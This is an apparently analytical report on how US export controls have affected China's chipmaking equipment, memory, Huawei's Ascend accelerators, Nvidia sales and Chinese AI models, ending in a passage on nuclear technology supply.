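Chinese chipmakers bought so much foreign equipment that they could not install it all. In July 2024 the heads of ASML and ASM, another Dutch toolmaker, told investors that Chinese customers would probably buy less while they put earlier purchases to use. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, according to AI Futures Project and The Substrate. It can still buy one of ASML's immersion models, the NXT:1980Di, though a bill in the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would block those sales. ASML earned about 16 percent of its revenue in China in the first half of 2026, down from more than a third in 2024.

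These purchases make the effects of denial very hard to judge. The most important machines SMIC uses to make its 7 nm chips are Dutch. Growing output does not show that China has overcome the loss of foreign tools, because it still has most of them. It also does not show that the controls were pointless, since SMIC might have made more and better chips with EUV machines and a free choice of suppliers. A better test will come when SMIC needs more immersion machines than it can import, or when the ones it has wear out and ASML can't service them.

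Stockpiling also distorts Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market. In 2023, as purchases of foreign tools surged, that share was 9.6 percent by CSIS's count, or 15 percent by an estimate from the research firm Bernstein, no clear improvement on the years before the controls. It rose to 25 percent in 2024 and 35 percent in 2025, according to the CSIS paper by Shivakumar and co-authors. Domestic sales grew, but part of the increase in share may reflect the end of the stockpiling.

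### Etching, deposition and polishing

CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, compared Chinese toolmakers' shares of the world market in 2019 and 2024, using revenue that companies report to TechInsights. The Chinese share rose from under 3 percent to almost 9 percent in etching and cleaning, from 2 to 7 percent in deposition, and by 8 percentage points in polishing, but hardly changed in lithography.

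The timing of China's gains in polishing equipment fits the argument that controls speed up its chip program. China's share rose from 1.5 percent in 2022 to almost 11 percent in 2023, the first full year under the new equipment rules. Nearly all of the gain went to Hwatsing, a company that grew out of research Tsinghua University began in 2000. Hwatsing already had a product ready when the controls gave Chinese factories a reason to buy it. In dry stripping, which removes leftover photoresist, China's 35 percent share depends mostly on Mattson, an American company that a Beijing state firm bought in 2016.

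China advanced least in the most difficult technologies. Its share in atomic layer deposition, which builds films one layer of atoms at a time and matters most at advanced nodes, was still below 1 percent in 2024. These figures exclude any machines that a company like Huawei builds for its own use.

Shivakumar and co-authors think the domestic gains also come mainly from older nodes. Naura, China's leading toolmaker, reportedly supplies 60 percent of certain furnaces on SMIC's 28 nm lines. Shivakumar and co-authors say the 35 percent share beats a Made in China 2025 target of 30 percent, but that share covers equipment for every node, while the roadmap Allen quotes set the target for 20 to 14 nm equipment.

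### China's own lithography machines

The state-backed company SMEE has worked on lithography since 2002, but has sold very few of its 90 nm machines because Chinese chipmakers did not trust them and ASML's were better. In July 2026 Reuters reported that another company, the state-owned Shanghai Aishengna, had begun producing immersion machines. The Straits Times' version of the story, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), relies on one unnamed source and on earlier reporting by The Information. Aishengna planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. ASML makes about 130 a year, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026).

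Aishengna absorbed teams from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, a start-up linked to Huawei. According to Slashdot's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools*, SMIC has been testing a Yuliangsheng machine since September 2025, and most parts of the new machines are domestic. Tom's Hardware compares Yuliangsheng's design to an ASML model from 2008 and says SMIC might use it for 28 nm chips by 2027. Going below 10 nm would take a redesigned machine and several more years. JP Morgan analysts also warned that a handful of machines is little evidence that they can process thousands of wafers reliably.

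Even a Chinese-made lithography machine needs imported photoresist. Chinese suppliers have less than 1 percent of the market for the kind used in immersion lithography, according to James (2026), in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*.

The government founded Aishengna in August 2023, a month before Dutch controls on immersion machines took effect, so the company was very likely a response to denial. But the goal of making immersion machines domestically predates the controls. The 2015 roadmap called for them before 2025, and production is running at least a year and a half behind that schedule.

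China's EUV efforts are at a much earlier stage. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype with the help of former ASML engineers and parts from older ASML machines. The prototype produced EUV light but had not made working chips. People on the project said building it would have been nearly impossible without the former ASML staff, which supports the view that the main obstacle is a lack of tacit knowledge.

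In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a separate EUV light source. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) gives its power as 15 watts, while ASML's production machines need 250 watts or more. The company claims that 90 percent of the parts are Chinese and that mass production is three to five years away. Experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China could build a commercially viable EUV machine within a decade. One, the Korean engineer Ahn Jin-ho, suspected that such announcements were partly meant to persuade Washington that its controls were futile. Another saw pressure on state-funded projects to show results.

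AI Futures Project and The Substrate used ASML's history to estimate when China could use its own EUV machines for commercial 5 nm production. They judge the Shenzhen prototype similar to machines that ASML demonstrated in 2006 or 2008. TSMC first used EUV for commercial 5 nm production in 2020, 12 to 14 years later, and adding that gap to 2025 gives 2037 to 2039. Counting instead from the start of each country's EUV program gives 2038 to 2044. For Chinese immersion machines able to make 7 nm chips in volume, the same two methods give 2032 to 2038.

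ASML's history alone is weak evidence for how quickly China will develop EUV machines. China could move faster because it already knows which approach worked, has hired people who made it work, and may get substantial help from AI in simulation and software. But it could also move more slowly, because ASML developed its machines with TSMC, Samsung and Intel, and China's chipmakers are less experienced partners. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis is more optimistic about China and predicted in March 2026 that it would have fully domestic DUV machines and early EUV ones by 2030. His prediction is closer to a forecast based on ASML's history than it looks, since ASML needed more than a decade to get from early EUV machines to commercial production.

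The forecast assumes that serious Chinese work on EUV began in 2021, two years after the Dutch license was canceled. If that is right, denial probably meant that China will be able to make an EUV machine sooner than it otherwise would have. Denial also delayed China's ability to use one, possibly by almost twenty years.

### Memory

China's two main memory makers fared differently. CXMT makes DRAM, the working memory of computers and phones. Its growth helped raise China's share of the world DRAM market from almost nothing to 5 percent in about five years, according to the 2025 CSIS paper. YMTC, which makes flash memory for storage, had caught up with the world's leaders by 2022. The United States added it to the Entity List that December, and Allen counts flash memory and phone chip design among the fields in which American controls reversed Chinese progress, at least for a time.

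High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is stacked DRAM that feeds data to an AI accelerator fast enough to keep it busy. The United States restricted its sale to China in December 2024, and Chinese companies had bought large amounts from Samsung in the months before. CXMT was developing HBM before the restriction and had produced samples by May 2024. By late 2025 it had reportedly sent customers samples of HBM3, a generation that the Korean company SK Hynix began mass-producing in 2022. The Korean makers moved on to HBM4 in 2026. This suggests that CXMT is at least three or four years behind, and it still has much to do to get from samples to volume production. The restriction is too recent to have had much effect on what CXMT can make.

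### Late 2026

SMIC's revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, with 90.8 percent of it from China, according to Ma (2026), *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. TSMC's revenue was about ten times as much in the same quarter a year earlier. 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026), a report by a Chinese news site, gives SMIC's capacity as 1.117 million wafers a month, counted as if all were 8 inches across, with 97.3 percent of it in use. SMIC earned about $1,008 for each such wafer, by the report's calculation. An advanced wafer sells for several times that, so most of SMIC's output must still be older kinds of chips.

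| | Lithography | Other factory equipment | Foundry | HBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic share | 4% of world sales of one older type, almost none of the rest (2024) | 35% of the Chinese market, lithography included (2025) | About 30% of the chips China uses, memory included (2025) | Unknown |
| Best product | Immersion machine for 28 nm, in testing (2026) | Furnaces in production at 28 nm | Improved 7 nm (2025) | HBM3 samples (2025) |
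| Yield | Does not apply | Does not apply | Under a third of TSMC's at advanced nodes (early 2024) | Unpublished |
| Output | 5 machines planned for 2026, about 20 for 2027 | No overall count | 1.117 million wafers a month at SMIC, all nodes (2026) | Unknown |
| Foreign dependence | Photoresist and some parts | Advanced deposition tools, some parts | ASML's immersion machines | Stockpiled Korean chips, foreign equipment |

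The market shares are estimates from sales data, and SMIC's capacity comes from its quarterly results. The lithography figures are planned output, and the yield and HBM3 figures come from unnamed sources.

### The disagreement at CSIS

Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell argue that the controls led Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips and equipment, which decades of government pressure had mostly failed to do. The companies had preferred foreign products, which were better, but their interests matched the government's once they feared losing access. In this view, the main effect of the controls was to guarantee customers for Chinese suppliers. The three also write in an earlier CSIS paper that Beijing used to fund mainly factories because it assumed it could keep buying Western technology, but now puts far more into research.

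Allen replies that China's drive for self-sufficiency began before the controls, and that China has often succeeded without pressure from them. It now dominates the production of both solar cells and the machines that make them, which resemble simpler versions of chipmaking equipment. Chinese electric car makers learned from Tesla, whose Shanghai factory gets more than 95 percent of its parts locally. In chips, Allen finds that China's progress toward its targets depends on each technology's complexity and market, not on how strictly the United States controls it.

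China caught up in solar cells and cars without export controls, but this doesn't show that it would have done so in chipmaking equipment, where domestic suppliers had made little headway by 2021. Allen also argues that if the United States offered to sell China nuclear submarines, China would buy them, copy them and keep building its own. But unlike a navy, which follows government orders, a chipmaker with a free choice will usually buy the machine with the higher yield. ASML's dominance in Chinese lithography suggests that open trade can deprive a domestic supplier of customers.

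The targets of 2015 offer some help here, because the government set them when it still expected to have access to foreign technology.

| Target | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic chips meet 70% of Chinese demand | 2025 | About 30% in 2025 |
| Half of 90 nm lithography machines are domestic | Before 2020 | Very few sales |
| 30% of equipment for 20–14 nm is domestic | Before 2025 | Unknown, since the 35% of 2025 covers all nodes |
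| Domestic immersion DUV machines | Before 2025 | Production began in 2026 |
| Domestic EUV machines | Before 2030 | Prototype in 2025 |

China has not clearly beaten any of these targets. In 2024, Bernstein's analysts expected it to beat the roadmap's other targets for chip design and manufacturing, but possibly miss those for equipment and materials. The table is evidence against a large acceleration but can't rule out a modest one, because the plans were ambitious and China might have missed them by more without the controls.

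Allen's figures on research spending suggest that denial may have helped Chinese chip equipment makers most before 2022. The eight largest publicly traded ones increased their research spending very quickly from 2015, and the growth slowed somewhat after 2021. Allen tentatively argues that the American actions of 2018 to 2020 frightened Chinese companies and officials into supporting domestic suppliers while those suppliers could still legally buy American parts and hire American experts. In this account, the rules of 2022 and 2023 took away much of that access when the suppliers already had about as much money as they could use. Allen acknowledges that stockpiling may also explain the slowdown, since factories full of new foreign machines had less need of Chinese ones.

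## China's AI accelerators since the October 2022 controls

The most sensitive chips made in China are AI accelerators, which do the arithmetic for training and running AI models. Nvidia, an American company, leads the world market, and Huawei is its main Chinese rival. TSMC makes Nvidia's best chips. The United States restricts both the finished accelerators that China can buy and the tools and memory it needs to make its own. Restricting finished accelerators may increase Chinese production, while restricting tools and memory may reduce it.

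### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The October 2022 rules covered finished accelerators as well as chipmaking equipment. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* says one aim was to strangle the Chinese AI industry, because Washington did not think it could keep chips from China's military while selling them to Chinese companies.

A chip fell under the rules only if it exceeded two limits. One was for "total processing performance":

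performance score = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

The October 2022 controls restricted chips that exceeded both of two limits, one on computing performance and one on how fast a chip exchanges data with its neighbors. The performance limit was a score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the numbers used. Nvidia's H100 can do 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a score of about 15,800. Nvidia slowed the chip's connection to its neighbors and sold China this version as the H800, which kept the H100's full speed at AI arithmetic. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* criticizes the rule for relying on connection speed and for underestimating how far large numbers of weaker chips could substitute for better ones.

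In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the connection test and extended the controls to more chips, as Access Partnership's *Access Alert* explains. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had about 15 percent of the H100's score but slightly faster memory, so it was still useful for running models trained on other chips.

| Period | Best Nvidia AI chip that Washington let China buy | Performance score |
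|---|---|---|
| Until October 2022 | A100 | 4,992 |
| October 2022 to October 2023 | H800 | 15,832 |
| October 2023 to April 2025 | H20 | 2,368 |
| April to July 2025 | None of this class | |
| July to December 2025 | H20, with a license | 2,368 |
| Since December 2025 | H200, with a license | 15,832 |

For its first year, then, the policy let China buy a chip with three times the score of the one it had just banned.

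The Biden administration's last major step was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. It divided the world into tiers, with few limits for close allies, caps for most other countries and a near-total ban for China and other arms-embargoed states. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It formally withdrew most of the rule only in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

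Policy on Nvidia's H20 chip changed even faster. In April 2025 the administration began requiring a license to export it to China, which stopped sales. In July it said it would grant licenses, and in August it agreed with Nvidia to take 15 percent of the revenue. Fortune (2025) reported late that month that a few Chinese customers had licenses but that Nvidia had shipped nothing under them. Nvidia estimated that the restrictions cost it about $8 billion in sales in one quarter.

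In 2025 the Chinese government also discouraged purchases of Nvidia chips. Regulators summoned Nvidia in July over alleged security risks in the H20, according to Caixin Global (2025), and the government banned certain Nvidia chips in September, according to Semafor's *China tech companies tout AI chip advancements* (2025). ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), a Russian report based on The Register, says the American ban on the H20 alarmed Beijing and led it to push companies toward domestic chips.

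President Trump said in December 2025 that China could buy the H200, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing applications to export such chips case by case instead of usually refusing them. The U.S. government would collect 25 percent of the price. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming et al., 2026) calculates that the change could cut the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold. Those figures are roughly the performance of the B300, Nvidia's best chip of 2025, divided by that of the H20 and the H200 respectively.

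Few Nvidia H200 chips reached China at first. According to US House committee figures in Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), companies sought permission to ship 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and the administration approved 879,000. But in July an American official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached China, according to Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. Beijing let in the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that each company's American allowance was thought to be up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

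Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in its third quarter. On 17 November 2026 it said it had stopped shipping them and expected no more such sales, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). American policy still allows H200 sales to China in principle, but Nvidia is not supplying the chip.

The American and Chinese governments have both helped close the Chinese market to Nvidia. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown University researcher quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), thinks Beijing would rather build demand for Chinese chips than depend on better American ones. Beijing's policy resembles Napoleon's ban on British goods, except that it came after three years of American restrictions had shown Chinese companies that their supply could stop at any time. At least part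 of China's protection of its chipmakers is therefore an indirect effect of denial.

### Huawei's Ascend chips

Huawei announced its first Ascend accelerators in 2018, before it was on the Entity List. Caixin Global (2025) reported that the Ascend 910 outperformed the mainstream Nvidia chips of the time. TSMC made the chip, so its performance was an achievement in design rather than manufacturing for Huawei.

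| Year | Huawei chip | Speed (H100 = 1) | Memory speed, terabytes a second | Leading Nvidia chip | Speed (H100 = 1) | Memory speed, terabytes a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Ascend 910 | 0.26 | 1.2 | V100 | 0.13 | 0.9 |
| 2023 | Ascend 910B | About 0.3 | 1.6 | H100 | 1 | 3.4 |
| 2025 | Ascend 910C | About 0.8 | 3.2 | B300 | About 2.5 | 8 |
| 2026 | Ascend 950DT | 0.5 | 4 | Rubin | About 9 | 22 |

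The speeds are theoretical maximums, for 16-bit arithmetic up to 2025 and 8-bit arithmetic in 2026.

After losing TSMC as its manufacturer in 2020, Huawei redesigned its AI accelerator so that SMIC could make it. In 2024, a Huawei executive said the resulting chip, the 910B, reached 80 percent of the performance of Nvidia's A100 in some training tests and beat it by 20 percent in others (Silicon UK, *Huawei Claims AI Chip Equals Nvidia*). Nvidia had released the A100 in 2020 and had since replaced it with a newer chip.

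Huawei's 910C combines two processor dies (pieces of silicon) in one package. It was the leading example of Chinese self-reliance in 2025, but many of its parts were foreign. Epoch AI (2026), an AI research organization, cites a teardown that found dies made by TSMC and memory from South Korea. Huawei had bought about $500 million of wafers from TSMC through another company, Sophgo, in violation of the controls.

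The 950, Huawei's flagship for 2026, relies much more than the 910C on the Chinese foundry SMIC. Huawei shrank each of its two dies from about 665 square millimeters to 400, probably because SMIC's yields are poor on large dies. The 950 has less raw power than the 910C. Epoch AI counts it as about half an H100, while Epoch's totals imply about 0.8 for a 910C. This measure slightly understates the 950, which is faster at much AI work because it supports 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic that the 910C's hardware does not.

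The 950 comes in two versions because fast memory is scarce. The 950PR, in production since early 2026, has slower memory and suits the first stage of answering a user, when the model processes the question. The 950DT has faster memory for the second stage, when the model generates its answer one token at a time and must fetch its parameters from memory for each token.

Some analysts quoted in the Macau Daily Times rate the 950 series as roughly comparable to Nvidia's H200, a much higher rating than half an H100. Both ratings are defensible because the 950DT has about as much memory as the H200, and its memory is almost as fast, but it does only half as many calculations per second.

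Huawei plans to double the computing power of each new generation. It originally scheduled the Ascend 960 for the end of 2027 and the 970 for the end of 2028 (Fortune, 2025). It has since moved one version of the 960 forward to early 2027, according to *China's AI superchip set to reshape the 'arms race'* (Thompson, 2026). Epoch AI thinks most of the improvement will have to come from putting more silicon in each package, because SMIC will be able to pack transistors only slightly more densely by 2028.

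### Other Chinese chips and the software problem

The controls hurt some of Huawei's Chinese rivals before helping them. The start-up Biren announced a chip in August 2022 that it compared with Nvidia's best, but two months later TSMC suspended production for Biren because of the new rules.

Cambricon benefited more clearly when the H20 became unavailable. Its revenue rose by about 4,300 percent in the first half of 2025, though from almost nothing. Cambricon and Baidu-backed Kunlun make chips compatible with CUDA, the Nvidia software that most AI developers have learned to use. Alibaba and other internet companies also design chips for their own data centers.

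Huawei's Ascend chips use its own software, CANN, which developers find much harder to use than Nvidia's. In 2025 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends. Epoch AI reports that Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia chips. Huawei has, however, trained its own Pangu models on thousands of Ascends.

The argument for acceleration is quite strong in software. Nvidia improved its CUDA software over many years partly because demanding customers kept finding faults in it. Chinese AI companies had little reason to do the same for Huawei's equivalent, CANN, while they could buy Nvidia chips. Now they have a reason, and Huawei has published much of CANN's code so that they can fix it themselves. Huawei's chip design subsidiary says the software barrier has fallen a good deal in the past 18 months, and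 DeepSeek has released tools that make Huawei's Ascend chips easier to use. Epoch AI accepts that these changes could make the chips more useful than their specifications suggest, but still considers CANN years behind.

### Linking many weaker chips

A large AI model is too big for any single accelerator, so developers divide it among many chips. Each chip does its share of the arithmetic, then exchanges results with the others before the next step. A company with weaker chips can therefore use more of them, as long as the chips do not spend too much time waiting for data. The useful speed of the whole system is

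system speed = number of chips × maximum speed of each × share of that speed achieved

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs in 16 racks with optical cables. Nvidia's competing system, the NVL72, links 72 chips in one rack with copper wires. For 16-bit arithmetic, in millions of billions of operations a second, their maximum speeds are

Huawei: 384 × 0.78 ≈ 300
Nvidia: 72 × 2.5 = 180

The theoretical peak speed of Huawei's system is two-thirds higher than that of Nvidia's. If Nvidia's system reaches 40 percent of its peak, Huawei's needs to reach only 24 percent of its own to match it, so Huawei's software can be considerably weaker.

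Huawei's system uses more than five times as many chips as Nvidia's. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that it also draws almost four times as much electricity, so each calculation takes over twice the energy. China can supply that electricity more easily than most countries. InnovationAus' *Huawei hypes long-range chip plans in challenge to Nvidia* cites an analyst who describes Huawei as using China's ample power supply and its own strength in networking to offset weaker chips. But China's most serious shortage is of chips, so a method that needs five times as many is a poor solution.

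Communication between chips is also harder in larger systems. In the CloudMatrix 384 and the NVL72, any chip can exchange data with any other at full speed. Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is due by the end of 2026 and links up to 8,192 chips, but it can't maintain full speed between all of them. It connects 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group and eight groups in the whole system, and data traveling between groups passes through shared links that may be congested. Developers have to arrange the work so that the chips that communicate most are close together. A system with thousands of chips and optical parts also has more frequent failures than a single rack.

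"Mixture of experts" models suit this arrangement. Each consists of many smaller networks and uses only a few of them for each piece of text, so Huawei can spread the networks across a large system. Epoch AI considers Huawei most competitive in such systems, but Huawei has not published the figures needed to judge how well the largest ones will work.

### Market share, output and the frontier gap

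Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said in September 2026 that the company's Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China, though he conceded that reliable figures are hard to get. He also said Huawei's chips were weaker than imported ones and that the company could not make enough even for Chinese customers.

Other estimates support Xu's claim for the year as a whole. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) cites a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that the foreign share of China's AI server market will fall from 34 percent in 2025 to 21 percent in 2026. The share held by Chinese chip suppliers is forecast to rise from 46 to 56 percent, and the share of chips that internet companies design for themselves from 20 to 23 percent. Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China's AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout* puts Huawei's 2026 AI chip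 revenue at about $12 billion, based on orders. That averages $3 billion a quarter, so Nvidia was not far behind in the one quarter when it delivered many H200s.

Market share can rise without any improvement in Chinese chips. Suppose Chinese sales had stayed at their 2025 level of 66 units while foreign sales halved from 34 to 17. The Chinese share would have been

66 / (66 + 17) ≈ 80 percent

TrendForce forecasts almost exactly this for 2026. Chinese output did grow, but the share alone doesn't show that, or whether customers would choose an Ascend if they could freely buy an Nvidia chip. The 3.4 million chips in the license applications suggest that many would not. Even if some applications were duplicates or precautionary, the total is more than twice the number of chips Huawei expects to make in 2026.

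The market share also gives Huawei and Cambricon revenue and practice, as the infant-industry argument predicts. Output and performance will show whether that practice produces competitive chips.

Huawei is much further behind in output. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, and that Nvidia will sell 5.9 million chips. Each Ascend has about a seventh of the computing power of an Nvidia chip, so Huawei's chips would have about 4 percent of the total computing power of Nvidia's, or 880,000 H100 equivalents against 23 million. The top of Epoch AI's range is 6 percent.

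About a third of Huawei's 1.5 million chips also depend on foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled. The memory in the other million or so could come from Chinese suppliers, and those chips provide around 2 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's output. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei then relied entirely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory, it could produce about 1 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2028. These are model estimates with many uncertain inputs, and Huawei could again use slower memory to make more chips.

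In 2019, the gap between the best Chinese and American AI chips was, on paper, small or nonexistent. Epoch AI now estimates it at three to four years and expects it to stay there until at least 2030. It expects Huawei's Ascend 970, due in late 2028, to be the first Ascend chip to come close to Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024.

A steady lag in years can still mean a very large difference in performance. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's best chips doubled every 1.43 years, so a chip four years behind is slower by a factor of

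2^(4 / 1.43) ≈ 7

This is close to the present 6.75-fold gap between the B300 and the 950, although that figure is for 4-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI expects the gap to reach 17.5-fold in 2027, because Nvidia's next chips improve faster than the earlier trend.

| Measure | Estimate for 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chinese-designed share of China's AI server market | 79% |
| Huawei's output of computing power, compared with Nvidia's | Under 4% |
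| Frontier gap between Huawei's and Nvidia's chips | 3 to 4 years |

The three figures are compatible, because the first compares Huawei and its Chinese rivals only with the imports that two governments still let through.

China's past purchases allow a rough estimate of how much computing power it lost the use of, as opposed to how many chips it makes. Before the controls tightened, China bought between a fifth and a quarter of Nvidia's data center products. A fifth of Nvidia's 2026 output would be about 4.6 million H100 equivalents, five times what Huawei will make. The real loss is smaller, because Nvidia could not have supplied everyone and Chinese companies get some of its chips in other ways. But the estimate would have to be very wrong for China to have as much computing power as it would have had with open trade.

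Denial has had a more mixed effect on production. Huawei and Cambricon were designing accelerators before 2019, so denial did not start the industry. It has almost certainly led Chinese companies to buy more Chinese accelerators. But it also cut Huawei off from TSMC's factories, and Huawei's best chip would surely be better if TSMC made it.

### How far Chinese models lag

The best Chinese AI models are months behind the leading American ones. Epoch AI reported in early 2026 that the lag had averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14.

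The lag appears larger on some difficult tasks. *Sovereign by necessity?* describes a July 2026 evaluation by British and American government testers of the hacking skill of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. It finished the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest American models finished six or seven times. In a separate test on 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, which the best American models managed about 20 times. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the American scores show what those models can do rather than what an ordinary customer would get.

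Chinese chips lag by four years but Chinese models by only months, mainly because the best Chinese models do not depend much on Chinese chips for training. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that leading Chinese AI companies still train largely on Nvidia chips and use more domestic chips to run the finished models. Companies that are behind can also learn from published research and from the answers of American models.

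Domestic chips are becoming more important. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DTs at a data center in Inner Mongolia to run its models. That is equivalent to about 80,000 H100s and is half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Huawei recently raised the chip's price by 60 percent, citing tight component supplies. Chip scarcity therefore probably affects how many people can use Chinese models, and at what price, more than how good the best model is.

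### DeepSeek and efficiency under scarcity

In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, a model that matched some of the best American ones at a surprisingly low cost. The company reported that the final training run used 2,048 H800s for about 2.79 million chip-hours, or about 57 days. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to about $5.6 million, excluding earlier experiments, salaries and the cost of buying the chips. Meta had used about 31 million chip-hours on the similar H100 to train Llama 3.1, an open model that V3 generally matched or beat.

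Many people concluded that scarcity had forced DeepSeek to be efficient, and one of its methods clearly fits that explanation. The H800's connections to other chips were slower than the H100's, and DeepSeek set aside part of each H800 to manage communication. It would have had much less reason to do this with H100s.

DeepSeek's other savings are harder to credit to the controls. Its V3 model is a mixture of experts that uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each piece of text, and much of its training used 8-bit numbers. These methods save money on any chip, and Western companies were already using mixtures of experts. Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, argued in January 2025 that V3's cost was roughly in line with the existing trend of falling prices. Amodei supports the export controls and his company competes with DeepSeek, but training costs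 were falling in the United States too.

Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) found in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* that after the 2022 controls, Chinese research put relatively more emphasis on ways to save computing power, such as compressing models. They also counted how often developers copied public AI software projects to work on them. Around major American policy events, weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 for Chinese projects and 0.012 for American ones.

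The comparison with American projects helps rule out a worldwide AI boom as the only cause, but not causes specific to China, such as the government's support for open software, which began well before the controls. The first controls also came weeks before the release of ChatGPT, which changed AI research everywhere.

Even if scarcity did make Chinese AI more efficient, DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies with far more chips could use them too. A method that halves the computation needed for training lets both sides do twice as much with the chips they have, which leaves their relative positions the same. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money, so he evidently didn't think efficiency had made up for the ban.

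### Smuggled chips and rented computing

Chinese access to banned chips makes it hard to judge the effects of denial. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were H100s, their combined computing power would be about a sixth of that of the chips Huawei will make in 2026. The Straits Times describes the smuggling of Nvidia's most advanced chips as modest.

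Renting computers abroad is easier on a large scale. The Chinese company iFlytek rented access to Nvidia's A100s after it could no longer buy them, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*. A customer in China can send its data and software to a data center in Malaysia, for example, and get back a trained model without any chip crossing the Chinese border. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access a path of least resistance for companies under restrictions. Many lawyers thought existing rules did not cover it. The House of Representatives passed a bill to close the gap in January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*.

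Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips, possibly abroad, but it doesn't describe the signs. Nobody outside the companies that built the models knows how much of the training used these chips. If the report is right, the quality of Chinese models is very little evidence of how good Chinese chips are. It also doesn't show that China can manage without American chips, because its companies would still be using them.

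DeepSeek's model, which some people cite as proof that denial failed, was trained on Nvidia chips that the United States had allowed China to buy. Those who argue that denial works because Huawei's Ascend chips are weak still have to explain why Chinese models are only months behind. Leaks in the controls also weaken the protection that denial gives Huawei, since a company that can rent Nvidia's Blackwell chips abroad has less need to buy Ascends and help improve their software.

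A new American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 may make the effects clearer. The Commerce Department's export control bureau says the rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the chip controls (BIS 2026). Morrison Foerster explains that exporters now need a license if they know that a data center will provide companies based in China with computing power above a total performance score of 12 million, equivalent to about 760 H100s. DeepSeek's V3 run would have used almost three times the limit. The rule also requires licenses to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned customers.

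Data centers that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. If the government enforces the rule, Chinese companies will have to train more of their models on Ascend chips, Nvidia chips they already own, or smuggled ones. If Chinese models fall further behind by 2028, that would suggest that foreign computing power had been hiding much of the effect of denial. If they remain several months behind, Chinese chips and methods would deserve more credit than they have earned so far.

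## Rival suppliers and the dispute over what delay is worth

A state that learns to make a technology can sell it to others or withhold it from them, and it has less reason to do what its former suppliers want. These effects can outlast any delay that denial causes, so critics of denial often care more about them than about when the state makes its first bomb or chip.

### Onward supply of nuclear technology

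By the early 1980s China, which had lost Soviet help two decades earlier, was supplying nuclear technology to other countries. According to the Wisconsin Project's *China Nuclear Milestones*, American intelligence discovered in 1983 that China had given Pakistan a tested bomb design. That year China also agreed to supply Algeria with a research reactor, and in the 1990s it made deals to supply power reactors to Pakistan and Iran. The bomb design that A. Q. Khan's network later sold to Libya probably came from China through Pakistan, since some of the papers Libya surrendered were in Chinese.

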